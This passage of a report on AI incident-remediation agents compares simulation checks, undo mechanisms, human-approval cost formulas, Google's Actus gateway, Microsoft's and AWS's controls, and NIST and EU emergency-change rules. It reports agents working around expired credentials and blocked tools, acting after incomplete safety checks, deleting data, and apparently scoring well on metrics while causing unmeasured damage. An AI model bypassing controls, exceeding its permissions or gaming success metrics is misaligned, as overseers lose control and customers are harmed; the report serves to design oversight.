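| Restart the checkout | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Move traffic to the other region | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The results for moving traffic make sense, since it goes ahead at night and needs a person's review at the peak. The result for the restart is a problem, because it passes the threshold only at the peak, even though its predicted effects are the same at both times. Moving traffic is so much more dangerous at the peak that B_max rises from 0.35 to 0.90, which makes the restart look mild by comparison. An agent could therefore get a risky repair through by adding a worse one to its list. Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the total traffic weight of all the shop's services, would prevent this.

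Another weakness is that the formula passes every configuration rollback, even one that the copy predicts will degrade every service. B(a) is never larger than B_max, so RC(a) is never lower than r(a), and a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90. The formula also would not penalise a rollback that reopened a security hole, since that affects neither speed nor errors.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each. They measured how often the system recovered within five minutes and how many previously unaffected services the repair degraded:

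| Method | Recovered | Other services degraded | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five action types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the agent to five types of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage compared with the unrestricted language model. This step needs no copy and no formula. The simulation took about eight seconds per repair, which is short compared with the time it takes to wake an engineer.

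With the threshold θ at 0.3, only 5 percent of actions went to a person and 94 percent of trials recovered. Removing the threshold reportedly cut recovery by 14 to 20 points from GuardedAct's usual level, to roughly 70 percent. It is hard to see how sending one action in 20 to a person could make so much difference.

Cai and colleagues accept that replayed measurements do not capture everything in production and that the dependency map may be incomplete. An outage also makes a repair's effects harder to predict. In the shop's last five minutes nobody could pay, so the warehouse and email services received no new orders. Once the repair works, waiting customers all try again, and those services may face a sudden rush that a copy replaying the quiet period is unlikely to predict. An exact copy with realistic traffic would be more reliable, but it would cost more and take longer to prepare.

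### Undoing repairs that make things worse

An agent avoids the differences between a copy and production if it makes the repair in the live system and reverses it when it does not help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that work this way. They measure how bad a failure is with

μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

where s is the state of the system, |A| the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability) and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

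Before a repair, the agent records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has risen, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the repair stays. In one example, draining a machine temporarily raises the severity from 12 to 18, but it ends at 9, so the repair stays. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

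Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each completed step never exceeds its starting value, because reading changes nothing, a repair that stays has not raised the severity, and a reversed repair restores the earlier state. The proof does not cover the states during a repair, which they treat as hidden because other agents do not see them. Customers still experience a severity of 30 while the faulty version is running.

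The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo is exact. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. A lock stops its own agents from making changes at the same time. But if an engineer or the release system changed the same service during the repair, the undo might erase those changes, as happened with the text files in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

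With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of tests on simulated cloud failures. The best competing agent solved six. STRATUS solved only two when Chen and colleagues limited it to one attempt, and three when they let it try again but not undo its failed attempts. Thirteen problems are a small sample and GPT-4o is old, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But all three versions of STRATUS used the same model, which makes the difference between three and nine fairly good evidence that failed repairs interfere with later ones.

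The result on a second set of tests, ITBench, is weaker. STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems, but in eight it benefited because the artificial faults disappeared when the affected programs restarted. A restart would not correct the wrong payment address.

### What "no worse than before" leaves out

The rule in STRATUS protects only what the severity formula counts. Suppose the checkout's queue has filled with unprocessed orders, causing three alerts and breaking two service-level agreements. If all the weights are 1, the severity is 5. The agent empties the queue by deleting the orders, every alert clears and the severity falls to 0. STRATUS then keeps the repair, although the shop has lost the orders.

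Benchmarks for these agents may miss the same mistake. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench does so if the alert clears. An agent that judges its repairs by alerts and service health can do well on such benchmarks while causing damage that neither the agent nor the benchmark measures.

*Incident-Arena* therefore checks more. It runs three realistic applications under steady traffic and gives agents 20 problems to solve. After a repair, the system must serve requests properly for three minutes without the agent's help. Hidden checks then restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and confirm that protected data is intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that empties a queue, grants overly broad access or switches off the traffic should fail. The best agent passed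 64.3 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of problems, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated method.

A company could add lost orders and missing security patches to its severity formula, but the formula can include only harms that someone has thought of and that a machine can measure quickly. A reopened security hole may do no damage for months, while the decision to keep or undo a repair is made within minutes.

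### Emails, payments and other outside effects

Some effects of a repair extend beyond the company's systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, explains that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent does not own what it has affected. Suppose a repair causes the checkout system to process its queue twice and charge 400 customers again. The undo agent can restore the configuration and the order database, but it can't take back the second charges, which have already gone to the bank.

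The best remaining option is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to database work on long transactions in the 1980s. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The shop could refund the 400 customers, but the refunds might not cover overdraft fees charged by their banks, and people may already have read the first email by the time a cancellation arrives.

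Undoing a repair can add to these effects. *Always-On Agents* describes cases where an agent restarts from a saved state and repeats an action that already went through, such as a payment. Restoring the shop's order queue from a copy made before the repair could charge customers a third time unless the payment system recognises the orders.

The shop can prevent some of this damage by delaying outside effects. It could hold confirmation emails and new charges for a few minutes after a repair, and release them once the service looks healthy. If the agent undoes the repair before then, none of the held emails or charges will have gone out. Customers would wait a little longer for confirmations. The shop would also have to build the delay into the checkout before an incident, because the agent cannot add it once the charges have gone out.

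## When a repair may go ahead without human approval

Requiring approval for a repair prolongs the outage but gives an engineer a chance to stop a mistake. While the online shop's agent waits for the engineer, customers still cannot pay. The shop should therefore require approval only if the mistakes the engineer would catch would do more harm than the wait.

### What an approval is worth

Approval is worth its delay when

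p · d · H > c · t

In this comparison, p is the chance that the proposed repair is wrong, d is the chance that the approver notices the error, and H is the harm the wrong repair would do. The damage per minute of outage is c, and approval takes t minutes. On average, approval prevents p × d × H of harm, and waiting for it adds c × t of outage damage.

Suppose 5 percent of the agent's repairs are wrong, the engineer notices 60 percent of the wrong ones, the outage costs $2,000 a minute, and approval takes ten minutes. Waiting for approval then costs $20,000. If a wrong repair would do $50,000 of harm, as a badly timed restart might, approval saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $1,500 on average, so the agent should go ahead alone. If it would do $5 million of harm, for instance by deleting the order database, approval saves $150,000 on average, so the agent should wait. The average saving equals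 the cost of the delay when a wrong repair would do about $667,000 of harm.

This threshold depends on how quickly the engineer can respond and how many customers are shopping. With made-up figures for three times of day, and p and d unchanged, the results are:

| Time | Damage per minute | Minutes of delay | Cost of delay | Approval pays if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, engineer at a desk | $2,000 | 2 | $4,000 | $133,000 |
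| Evening, engineer at dinner | $2,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $667,000 |
| 3 a.m., engineer asleep | $300 | 30 | $9,000 | $300,000 |

The engineer responds most slowly at 3 a.m., but waiting does less harm then than in the evening because so few customers are awake. It would therefore be a mistake for this shop to let the agent act alone at night because nobody is at a desk.

Early detection also helps, because an agent that finds a fault before it affects many users usually has time to ask for approval. At Reducto, according to Rachleff and colleagues, Devin detected worrying trends across several alerts and opened an incident long before the company's own production alerts fired.

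### Refused repairs and tired approvers

The formula assumes that the engineer never refuses a correct repair. Suppose the engineer refuses one correct repair in ten and then takes an hour to reach the same answer. This adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 60 × $2,000 = $11,400 to the average cost of asking and raises the evening threshold from $667,000 to about $1.05 million.

The value of p also varies widely between incidents. The agent might be wrong 1 percent of the time when errors start seconds after a release, but 20 percent of the time when a service slows down for no obvious reason. The shop would do better to estimate p for each type of incident than to use a single value, and to ask for approval mainly when the cause is unclear.

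The chance d that the approver notices a mistake probably falls as requests pile up. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that engineers who try to review four to ten times as much code line by line will tire and start rubber-stamping it. In *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda similarly says that people who approve every action an agent takes start to miss things. Both claims are plausible, but they are opinions, not measurements. A small change in d can matter a great deal. With $5 million at stake and a delay that costs $20,000, approval stops being worthwhile once the approver notices fewer than 8 percent of mistakes.

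Requiring approval for fewer repairs can make the remaining approvals more useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a month, 90 for restarts that could each do $5,000 of harm and ten for changes that could each do $5 million, and that 5 percent of each kind are mistakes. An engineer who reads all 100 might notice 20 percent of the mistakes, while one who reads only the ten dangerous requests might notice 60 percent. Dropping approval for restarts would then raise the expected savings from reviewing each dangerous request from $50,000 to $150,000. It would also avoid 90 delays a month, while giving up expected savings of only $50 per restart.

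### A perfect score on 17 faults

Agents' scores on repair tests have risen quickly. SREGym-Lite, a smaller edition of the *SREGym* test, has 17 faults, each modelled on a real production incident. In results collected by Rachleff and colleagues, the best score rose from 45.1 percent in July 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5, to 100 percent by October, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this improvement may come from the software around the models, because Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while both models with perfect scores in Cognition's own tests ran in Devin Oncall. However, a competing agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

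To succeed, an agent must identify the correct root cause and fix the live system in the same run, so a lucky restart without a correct diagnosis fails. But this definition of success does not mention side effects. An agent could apparently get full marks even if it restarted three healthy services or loosened a firewall rule along the way.

The score therefore doesn't measure p. It may make an agent look safer than it is, because a successful run can include a harmful step. It may also make an agent look less safe than it is, because an agent that recognises its limits and hands over to a person fails the test without damaging anything.

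Seventeen faults are also too few to establish a low error rate. An agent that failed 16 percent of the time would pass all 17 about once in 20 attempts. In the shop's example with $5 million at stake, approval remains worth its delay until the agent's error rate falls below 0.67 percent. The agent would have to make about 450 varied repairs in a row without a mistake to show with reasonable confidence that its error rate is that low.

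Rachleff and colleagues limit their conclusion to "contained systems" and point out that real investigations involve strange old software and vast amounts of telemetry. Their evidence from customers is promising but hard to convert into an error rate. At AngelList, Devin identifies the correct cause 3.5 times as often as the company's previous agent did, but we can't tell how often Devin is wrong without knowing how often the previous agent was right.

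### What Google has measured

Google handles enough incidents to measure small error rates, but its published outcome figures are about assistance to engineers. Besides the 10 percent cut in mitigation time from AI-written hypotheses, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a cut of roughly 44 percent from Investigation Dashboards. For each incident, these dashboards show the relevant measurements, similar past incidents, playbooks and the results of automated checks on one page. Google's product teams have written more than a hundred sets of these checks. When the dashboard finds a likely cause, the engineer can start the repair from a linked playbook.

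The 44 percent figure covers only incidents that the dashboards support, and these may be easier to resolve than others. The 10 percent figure is better evidence because it comes from a controlled comparison. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe no such comparison for the dashboards.

Both figures show that AI can shorten outages while people still decide on the repair. Better assistance can also strengthen the case for human approval in some incidents, because it shortens the review. If a good dashboard lets the shop's engineer judge a proposal in three minutes instead of ten, the evening delay costs $6,000, and approval is worth the cost whenever the harm could exceed $200,000.

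Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often AI Operator's unattended repairs of minor incidents succeeded, how much time they saved or how many did harm. They show one run in which the agent fixed the problem and one in which it misjudged the cause and failed. After the failure, another language model wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent.

At Google, an agent initially needs human approval for every repair. It may act without approval on one well-defined type of incident only after a sustained and statistically significant record of success, measured against repairs that human experts have verified. Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it names exactly the right target, including the program and its version, so recommending a rollback without those details counts as a failure.

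This is a much better basis for autonomy than a test with 17 faults, because the incidents are Google's own and new ones arrive constantly. Its weakness is that agents are scored against the expert's repair, so an agent loses marks for finding a better one and gains them for repeating the expert's mistake. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also do not publish the success rate an agent must reach, so other companies cannot copy it or judge whether it is strict enough.

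### A lost cache at Anthropic

At QCon London in March 2026, Palcuie said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, although that might change. Palcuie divides incident response into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting, and considers Claude superhuman only at observing.

On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to look into a rise in server errors. Within seconds, Claude found a bug in the code that handles images. It then noticed that the failing requests it examined contained exactly 22 images, that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, and that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same way. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed an ordinary bug report without calling the team that deals with account abuse.

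Claude did much worse with a recurring fault in its own infrastructure. The servers that run Claude cache intermediate results from text they have already processed, so they do not have to repeat the work for every new word. If they lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions solves this particular problem, but Palcuie expects similar mistakes in many other situations.

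Adding servers seldom destroys anything, so the direct harm from this repair is low, which is a reason not to wait for approval. But the repair does not address the cause, so the outage continues while everybody waits for it to work, and H has to include that time.

Approval may not help much either. According to Palcuie, Claude's explanation would immediately sway a new team member. The d in the formula is the chance of noticing the mistakes the agent actually makes, and a capable agent's mistakes usually look reasonable. An engineer who catches 60 percent of the errors planted in a training exercise may therefore catch far fewer in a real incident.

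Palcuie also worries that engineers' skills will fade if they rely on AI too much, according to a summary of the talk on daily.dev. This is an objection to asking for approval only in rare, dangerous cases, because the engineer may be less tired but will also have had less practice when a difficult request arrives. A company could address this by having engineers work through some incidents themselves, including ones the agent could have handled.

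Palcuie spoke several months before the perfect scores on SREGym-Lite, and current models may well diagnose the lost cache correctly. Even in March, agents could solve some problems of this kind. *The Agent that investigates itself* (Mehta, 2026) describes an alert about a falling cache hit rate in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. The agent searched its own logs and source code and first found that one of its models was not using the cache at all. However, the alert was already about the cache, so the agent did not have to distinguish a lost cache from a rise in demand.

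At Anthropic, Claude is now the first to respond when the systems that build and test code fail. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, about 44 tests on a new service stop running, and Claude traces the problem to a feature flag that someone turned on that morning. Mistakes in this work mostly delay developers rather than customers, so it is a sensible place to try repairs without approval.

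### Google's gateway and its stop button

Some companies want automatic controls to do part of the approver's job. At Google, a gateway called Actus checks AI Operator's repairs. To drain a site, AI Operator chooses the appropriate tool from a list that Actus provides, and Actus fills in the details to produce an exact plan. Actus then performs a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it. For a drain, Google's system also checks that there is enough capacity elsewhere and limits how many such actions can happen in a given period.

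If the risk is high or production is behaving oddly, Actus withdraws the agent's right to act alone on that request and sends the request to an engineer for approval. After a repair, Actus keeps checking whether it worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every repair in progress, block new ones, or make all agents ask for approval again.

If agents have no other route to production, the gateway guarantees that every repair has passed these checks, even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. It can catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss, such as two agents draining neighbouring sites at the same moment. It doesn't guarantee that the repair is right. For example, it checks that an incident is open, but not that the repair will end it. Even if the shop had such a gateway, its agent could still roll back a healthy release in response to a failure in the card company's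 systems.

The automatic return to human approval depends on a risk score, which could be wrong, and on an engineer being available. It could also work badly in a large outage. If a network fault disturbs all 40 of the shop's services, every proposed repair may look risky, and 40 requests would then reach the same engineer when delay does the most harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often Actus sends requests back to people or how long those requests wait.

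The Red Button works only if somebody notices the problem in time. It would help against agents that kept restarting services for ten minutes, but not against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Pausing a repair halfway can also cause problems, for instance if the agent has taken one site out of service but not yet added capacity at another.

### Microsoft's case for restricting the environment

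Microsoft made a broader argument in August 2026, in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, a post by Mehta about Azure SRE Agent. If a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still running the system "one click at a time". But the agent will eventually do something wrong, and neither its instructions nor any control it can alter will reliably prevent this. Microsoft therefore wants the controls to sit outside the environment in which the agent works. Four failures without any attacker led to this view:

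| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| After its GitHub token expired, it reconstructed the login procedure from its own source code, prompted a researcher to log in and saved the new tokens | The agent's code now runs in a separate virtual machine, away from the software that controls it, and real credentials never enter that machine |
| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a public text-recognition service | The virtual machine blocks outgoing connections unless Microsoft has allowed the destination |
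| It found a customer's credential and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tools' results before the model reads them |
| It shut down a virtual machine after only three of five required safety checks | Microsoft is building a separate guard that assesses each action before it runs |

Tools in the virtual machine receive a placeholder instead of a credential, so an agent gains nothing by copying the placeholder. When a tool makes a request, a proxy outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for a real credential that works only once, for one operation at one destination.

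Restricting the agent's environment comes close to a guarantee against credential theft and against data being sent to unknown websites, because the agent's requests to do either will fail. It offers much less protection against a bad repair. A remediation agent needs to restart servers, so its environment has to allow restarts, including harmful ones. Microsoft acknowledges this in its account of the shutdown, in which the agent was properly authorized but took the wrong action.

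In one case, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent's memory included a similar situation in which a shutdown had been safe, so it went ahead with the shutdown. The approval policy did not cover the route the agent used, so nobody had a chance to refuse.

The planned guard would judge an action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it. A clearly unresponsive test server could be restarted at once, while a restart of an important database, or any action with missing evidence, would wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design. Until it is ready, people approve every change and the system blocks deletions. These limits presumably describe Microsoft's own practice, since its customers can already choose Autonomous mode.

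A simpler rule would probably have prevented the shutdown. The proxy could withhold the credential until all five checks had returned recent results, which requires no judgment by a language model. But someone has to list the required checks for every type of repair, and an agent facing a new type of incident will not have a list.

Microsoft has also found and closed two gaps in its controls. An agent could perform an action blocked in one tool by using another route, and an outside tool could quietly expand what it did after a customer had connected it. Similar gaps may remain, so a company that relies on a restricted environment should keep looking for other routes to each dangerous action.

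### AWS Greenlight and the limits of proof

With AWS Greenlight, people approve an agent's rules once and do not have to approve each action. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that an agent has no access to tools or network destinations until the company allows it. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and ways for the agent to reach resources it should not. It does this with automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic that can establish that a statement holds in every case without trying each one. Before accepting a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or a sandbox outside the agent then enforces the rules on every tool call.

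For the shop, a rule might let the agent move traffic only after a measurement has shown enough spare capacity in the other region. Greenlight could probably enforce this rule, because its rules can depend on what has already happened during a task, as Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, explains. Greenlight examines every order in which the agent might call its tools, including orders no tester would think of. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, a feature that Millward (2026) reports as well in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For example, if the shop's agent were allowed to read customer records and send emails, it could leak the records.

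AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the service by saying that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 loops leaves "about a 35% success rate" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the whole task, but a remediation agent can often notice a failed command and try again. Most repairs are also much shorter than 1,000 loops. At the same error rate, a repair of 20 commands has a 98 percent chance of having no errors.

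The calculation also includes every kind of error, whereas Greenlight prevents only errors that break a rule. If the agent misdiagnoses the fault and restarts the wrong service, and the rules allow restarts, the proof holds even though customers still cannot pay.

The proofs also depend on accurate tools because, as Dickson explains, Greenlight treats a tool's report of what it did as true. If a bug makes the capacity check return "enough", the agent may overload the other region without breaking the rule. A rule that uses one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some questions produce no answer, and the team then has to simplify the rule or keep a person in the process.

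The controls must also cover the routes through which the agent can act. AWS states that the gateway's rules apply to tool traffic that passes through it, and Dickson notes that Greenlight's permission check does not establish that the agent cannot reach another gateway. The PocketOS agent's deletion command would not have passed through a gateway for approved tools, although a sandbox that blocked unknown network destinations might have stopped it.

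Bellamkonda asks what Greenlight does when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight denies access by default, so it will probably block the action, at least if the action needs a tool the company has not allowed. Blocking is safe for a bank transfer, which can wait until Monday. But during an outage, blocking an unusual but correct repair lets the damage continue, and only a person can make an exception. The shop would therefore still need an engineer on call.

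Nobody has yet published results from using Greenlight for repairs. The early users in Pogorelec's report include a mortgage technology company and Delta Air Lines, which want their agents to follow lending and airline policies. AWS still requires a person to approve every change its own remediation agent makes.

### Approval on top of automatic checks

The formula can show whether human approval is still worth its cost once these controls are in place. Suppose automatic checks stop four out of five wrong repairs, so that p falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. With $5 million at stake and an engineer who notices 60 percent of mistakes, approval still saves $30,000 on average, more than the $20,000 cost of waiting. But mistakes that pass the checks probably look more convincing than those that fail. If the engineer notices only 30 percent of them, approval saves an average of $15,000, which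 is less than the cost of waiting.

At that rate, the shop would spend about $6.7 million on delays for each $5 million loss that the engineer prevented. A large company would let the agent go ahead, since it can absorb such a loss. A small shop might reasonably keep asking the engineer first, because the cost of the delays is spread over 333 repairs, while a single $5 million loss could bankrupt it.

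The shop could also reduce H directly. If the agent cannot delete the order database, the worst remaining mistake might cost $500,000, and approval would save only $1,500 per repair. The agent could then make those repairs without approval, and the engineer would have to do the rare deletion.

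## Emergency changes: whether an incident excuses an agent from prior review

An engineer who has to approve the online shop's rollback at 3 a.m. may need half an hour to wake up, log in and read the proposal. Change management allows for such cases with the emergency change, which follows a shortened procedure and gets part of its review afterwards. A company might want to put all of its agent's repairs in this class. The argument for doing so has three premises:

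1. Emergency changes may skip prior review, because waiting would do more harm than a mistake.
2. A remediation agent changes production only during incidents.
3. Every change that is meant to end an incident is an emergency change.

If all three premises are true, none of the agent's repairs need prior review. The third premise is the weakest, but it is easy to overlook because "incident" and "emergency" seem similar.

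### Incidents that are not emergencies

ITIL defines incidents broadly enough to include the shop's product photos taking three seconds to load instead of one, but it reserves emergency changes for more urgent work.

The second premise is false for some products. Azure SRE Agent also runs scheduled tasks, and NeuBird's agent can build and roll out security patches while everything is working. A company could exclude this work from the argument, but it would need a way to tell which of the agent's changes belong to an incident.

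The first premise, that waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents, is true of some changes and false of others, even in the same emergency. During the shop's evening outage, waiting for approval to restart a server does more harm than it prevents, but waiting for approval to delete the order database does much less harm than it prevents.

A person takes minutes to review a repair, but a simulation like GuardedAct's takes about eight seconds. In the evening, that delay costs the shop about $270, so the simulation pays for itself if it prevents $500,000 of harm once in every thousand repairs. Urgency can therefore excuse an agent from waiting for a person, but rarely from automatic checks.

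If a company accepted the argument anyway, the exception would soon cover most changes. Suppose the shop's agent makes 90 of every 100 changes to production. The normal procedure would cover only the other ten, and engineers in a hurry would have a reason to avoid it for those too, by asking the agent to "repair" whatever they wanted to release.

### NIST's rules

NIST, the US standards agency, sets out rules for changing computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that federal agencies use. Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change it will control. It must then review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it, considering the effects on security and privacy. It must also document its decisions, keep records for a period it chooses, and have a body such as a change advisory board oversee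 the process.

Read literally, CM-3 requires approval before any controlled change, even during an outage. It contains no exception for emergencies, and NIST's discussion of it includes "unscheduled or unauthorized changes". An earlier version, which Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* reproduces, mentioned emergency changes by name. NIST revised parts of the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change CM-3.

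NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, first published in 2011, accepts that an emergency may leave no time for the usual process. Organisations must still manage and control such changes, and the board reviews them "as soon as is practical" afterwards. They also need procedures for analysing, testing and approving a change after it has been made.

The emergency exception depends on a lack of time, not on the existence of an incident. If an organization's systems can test and record a rollback in ten seconds, there is time to do both, even if other steps have to wait.

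NIST also requires at least one authorised individual other than the requester to vet a change. Administrators and developers may not approve changes they proposed themselves, unless the organisation's procedures exempt that type of change. "Individual" presumably means a person, so approval by a language model through one of Azure's hooks would not meet the requirement.

### The EU's rules for financial firms

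The Digital Operational Resilience Act is the EU's law on the reliability of financial firms' computer systems. Article 17 of its technical standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), covers change management. The online shop is not a financial firm, but a company that processes the shop's card payments in the EU probably would be.

Article 17 applies to all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms must keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and carry them out. They must also plan how to abandon a change or recover if it fails. For emergency changes, including workarounds and patches, they need procedures with "adequate safeguards" and must document, reassess and approve the changes afterwards, so an emergency can delay approval but doesn't remove the need for it.

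| | NIST | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who may declare an emergency | Each organisation decides | Each firm decides |
| Who may approve a change | An authorised individual other than the requester | A function independent of those that request and make the change |
| What to record | The request, the decision and the reasons for it | Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes |
| When review follows an emergency change | "As soon as is practical" | After the change, with no deadline |

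Some organisations fill these gaps themselves. Under Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, for example, the change process should also cover how staff identify and deploy emergency changes.

The EU's independence rule concerns functions, so a bank could argue that a separate checking program is an independent approver. The argument would be weak if the same team built the agent and the checker, or if both used the same language model and were likely to make the same mistakes.

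An agent should have little trouble following the recording rules, even in an emergency. An engineer who makes a change during an outage may have to reconstruct the reasons from memory the next day, but an agent can record its purpose and expected outcome in a second or two before it acts. It might write, for instance, that within five minutes 98 percent of payments should succeed. A record made before the change is also better evidence than an explanation that a language model produces after something has gone wrong.

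### An agent that declares its own emergency

Suppose the shop's agent needs no approval while an incident is open, and may open incidents itself. It notices that the checkout is slightly slower than yesterday, so it opens an incident, marks it as an emergency and restarts all the checkout servers. The restart would pass a check like the one in Google's gateway, which requires every change to belong to an open incident.

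If declaring an emergency removes the need for approval, whoever declares it has in effect approved the change. An agent that could declare one would be proposing and approving its own repairs, which NIST and the EU both try to prevent.

The shop should let the agent open incidents but leave the decision to declare an emergency to an engineer, or to a monitoring rule that the agent cannot edit. If it forbade the agent to open incidents, it would lose early warnings like the one Devin gave at Reducto. The monitoring rule might declare an emergency when fewer than 80 percent of payments succeed for three minutes. If the agent notices trouble before then, it usually has time to ask somebody.

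Even a fixed rule can give the agent emergency powers because of its own mistake. If the 2 p.m. restart fails, payments drop below 80 percent and the agent gains emergency powers three minutes later. In that situation, the shop could let the agent reverse its latest change but require a person's approval for anything else.

### A slow page at 3 a.m.

At 3 a.m. the shop's photos start to load slowly, and the agent proposes restarting the image server. Few customers are awake, so the fault costs about $1 a minute, or $300 by the time an engineer is at a desk at 8 a.m. If a bad restart could leave the shop without photos for a morning and cost $20,000, approval saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $600 on average. The agent should wait, because that saving is more than the $300 cost of the delay.

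Having nobody there to approve restarting the image server makes the restart seem urgent, but it does not make the fault any worse. The shop may decide that the restart is safe enough to need no approval. That decision should apply equally at 2 p.m., when an engineer is available, because it is about the restart itself.

### Four hundred changes by morning

A network fault disrupts the shop overnight, and by 6 a.m. its agents have made 400 emergency changes, all awaiting review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take one engineer 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, so the engineer will probably approve most of the changes without reading them.

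Random checks are not much help when harmful changes are rare. If four of the 400 changes did lasting damage, an engineer who reviewed 40 at random would have about a 66 percent chance of missing all four. Grouping identical changes works better. If 380 of the changes were the same restart on different servers, the engineer could review them as one decision and the other 20 individually, which makes 21 reviews, or a little over five hours.

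An engineer who reviews a repair the next morning may well notice more mistakes than one asked to approve it at night, because by then the engineer is fully awake, has the full records and can see whether the repair worked. If a rollback at 3 a.m. reopens a security hole, finding it at noon can still limit the exposure to nine hours instead of months. But the review comes too late to recover orders if the agent deleted the only copy. Later review is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior approval only when harm builds up slowly and somebody can still reverse the change.

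The shop could also suspend its agents' emergency powers once 20 changes are awaiting review. In a large outage, this would stop the agents when customers need them most, so the shop should call in more engineers before the limit takes effect and let them raise it. The engineers might also find that the agents are the problem, since 400 changes in one night can mean the repairs are not working.

### A fix that outlives its emergency

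A shop's fraud check stops responding, and no payments can go through without it. An agent switches the check off and payments resume. The incident closes, but the check is still off a month later.

The emergency justified leaving fraud checks off for an evening, but not for a month. Once the fraud service recovered, waiting for a decision no longer lost the shop any sales, so there was no longer a reason to skip review. The shop now has a lasting change to its security that nobody has approved. The EU's rules cover this case because they require firms to reassess and approve workarounds, but they set no deadline, so a firm could leave the check off for a long time first. NIST's guide also recommends comparing a system's settings with the last approved version. That comparison should reveal the missing check, unless somebody has updated the approved version to match.

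An expiry date would force a decision, but switching the fraud check back on automatically could restart the outage if the fraud service is still down. A safer design would alert an engineer a few hours before the expiry time and have the agent try the check on 1 percent of payments before restoring it for all of them.

### Emergency access and its expiry

Companies already use expiry dates for emergency access. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from accounts of last resort. An organisation creates an emergency account in a crisis, and may skip the usual authorisation to do so quickly. A control in NIST's catalogue has the system disable or remove these accounts automatically after a set period. An account of last resort, which engineers often call a "break-glass" account, stays available permanently for times when the network or the normal sign-in fails.

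AWS recommends temporary access for most incidents. If a company normally lets only an automated process change production, AWS (2022) advises it to let people request wider permissions when that process fails, with an administrator approving each request. Cloudaware's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access*, a copy of AWS guidance, explains that the credentials expire and the user must then submit a new request. Break-glass access is for cases where the usual sign-in system is down.

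For break-glass accounts, Microsoft recommends passwords that do not expire and an alert to other administrators at every sign-in. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also advises companies to test the accounts every quarter and replace their credentials every 90 days. Regular replacement is compatible with passwords that do not expire, because a password that expires automatically might lock everyone out in a crisis, whereas an administrator who replaces one can check that the new one works.

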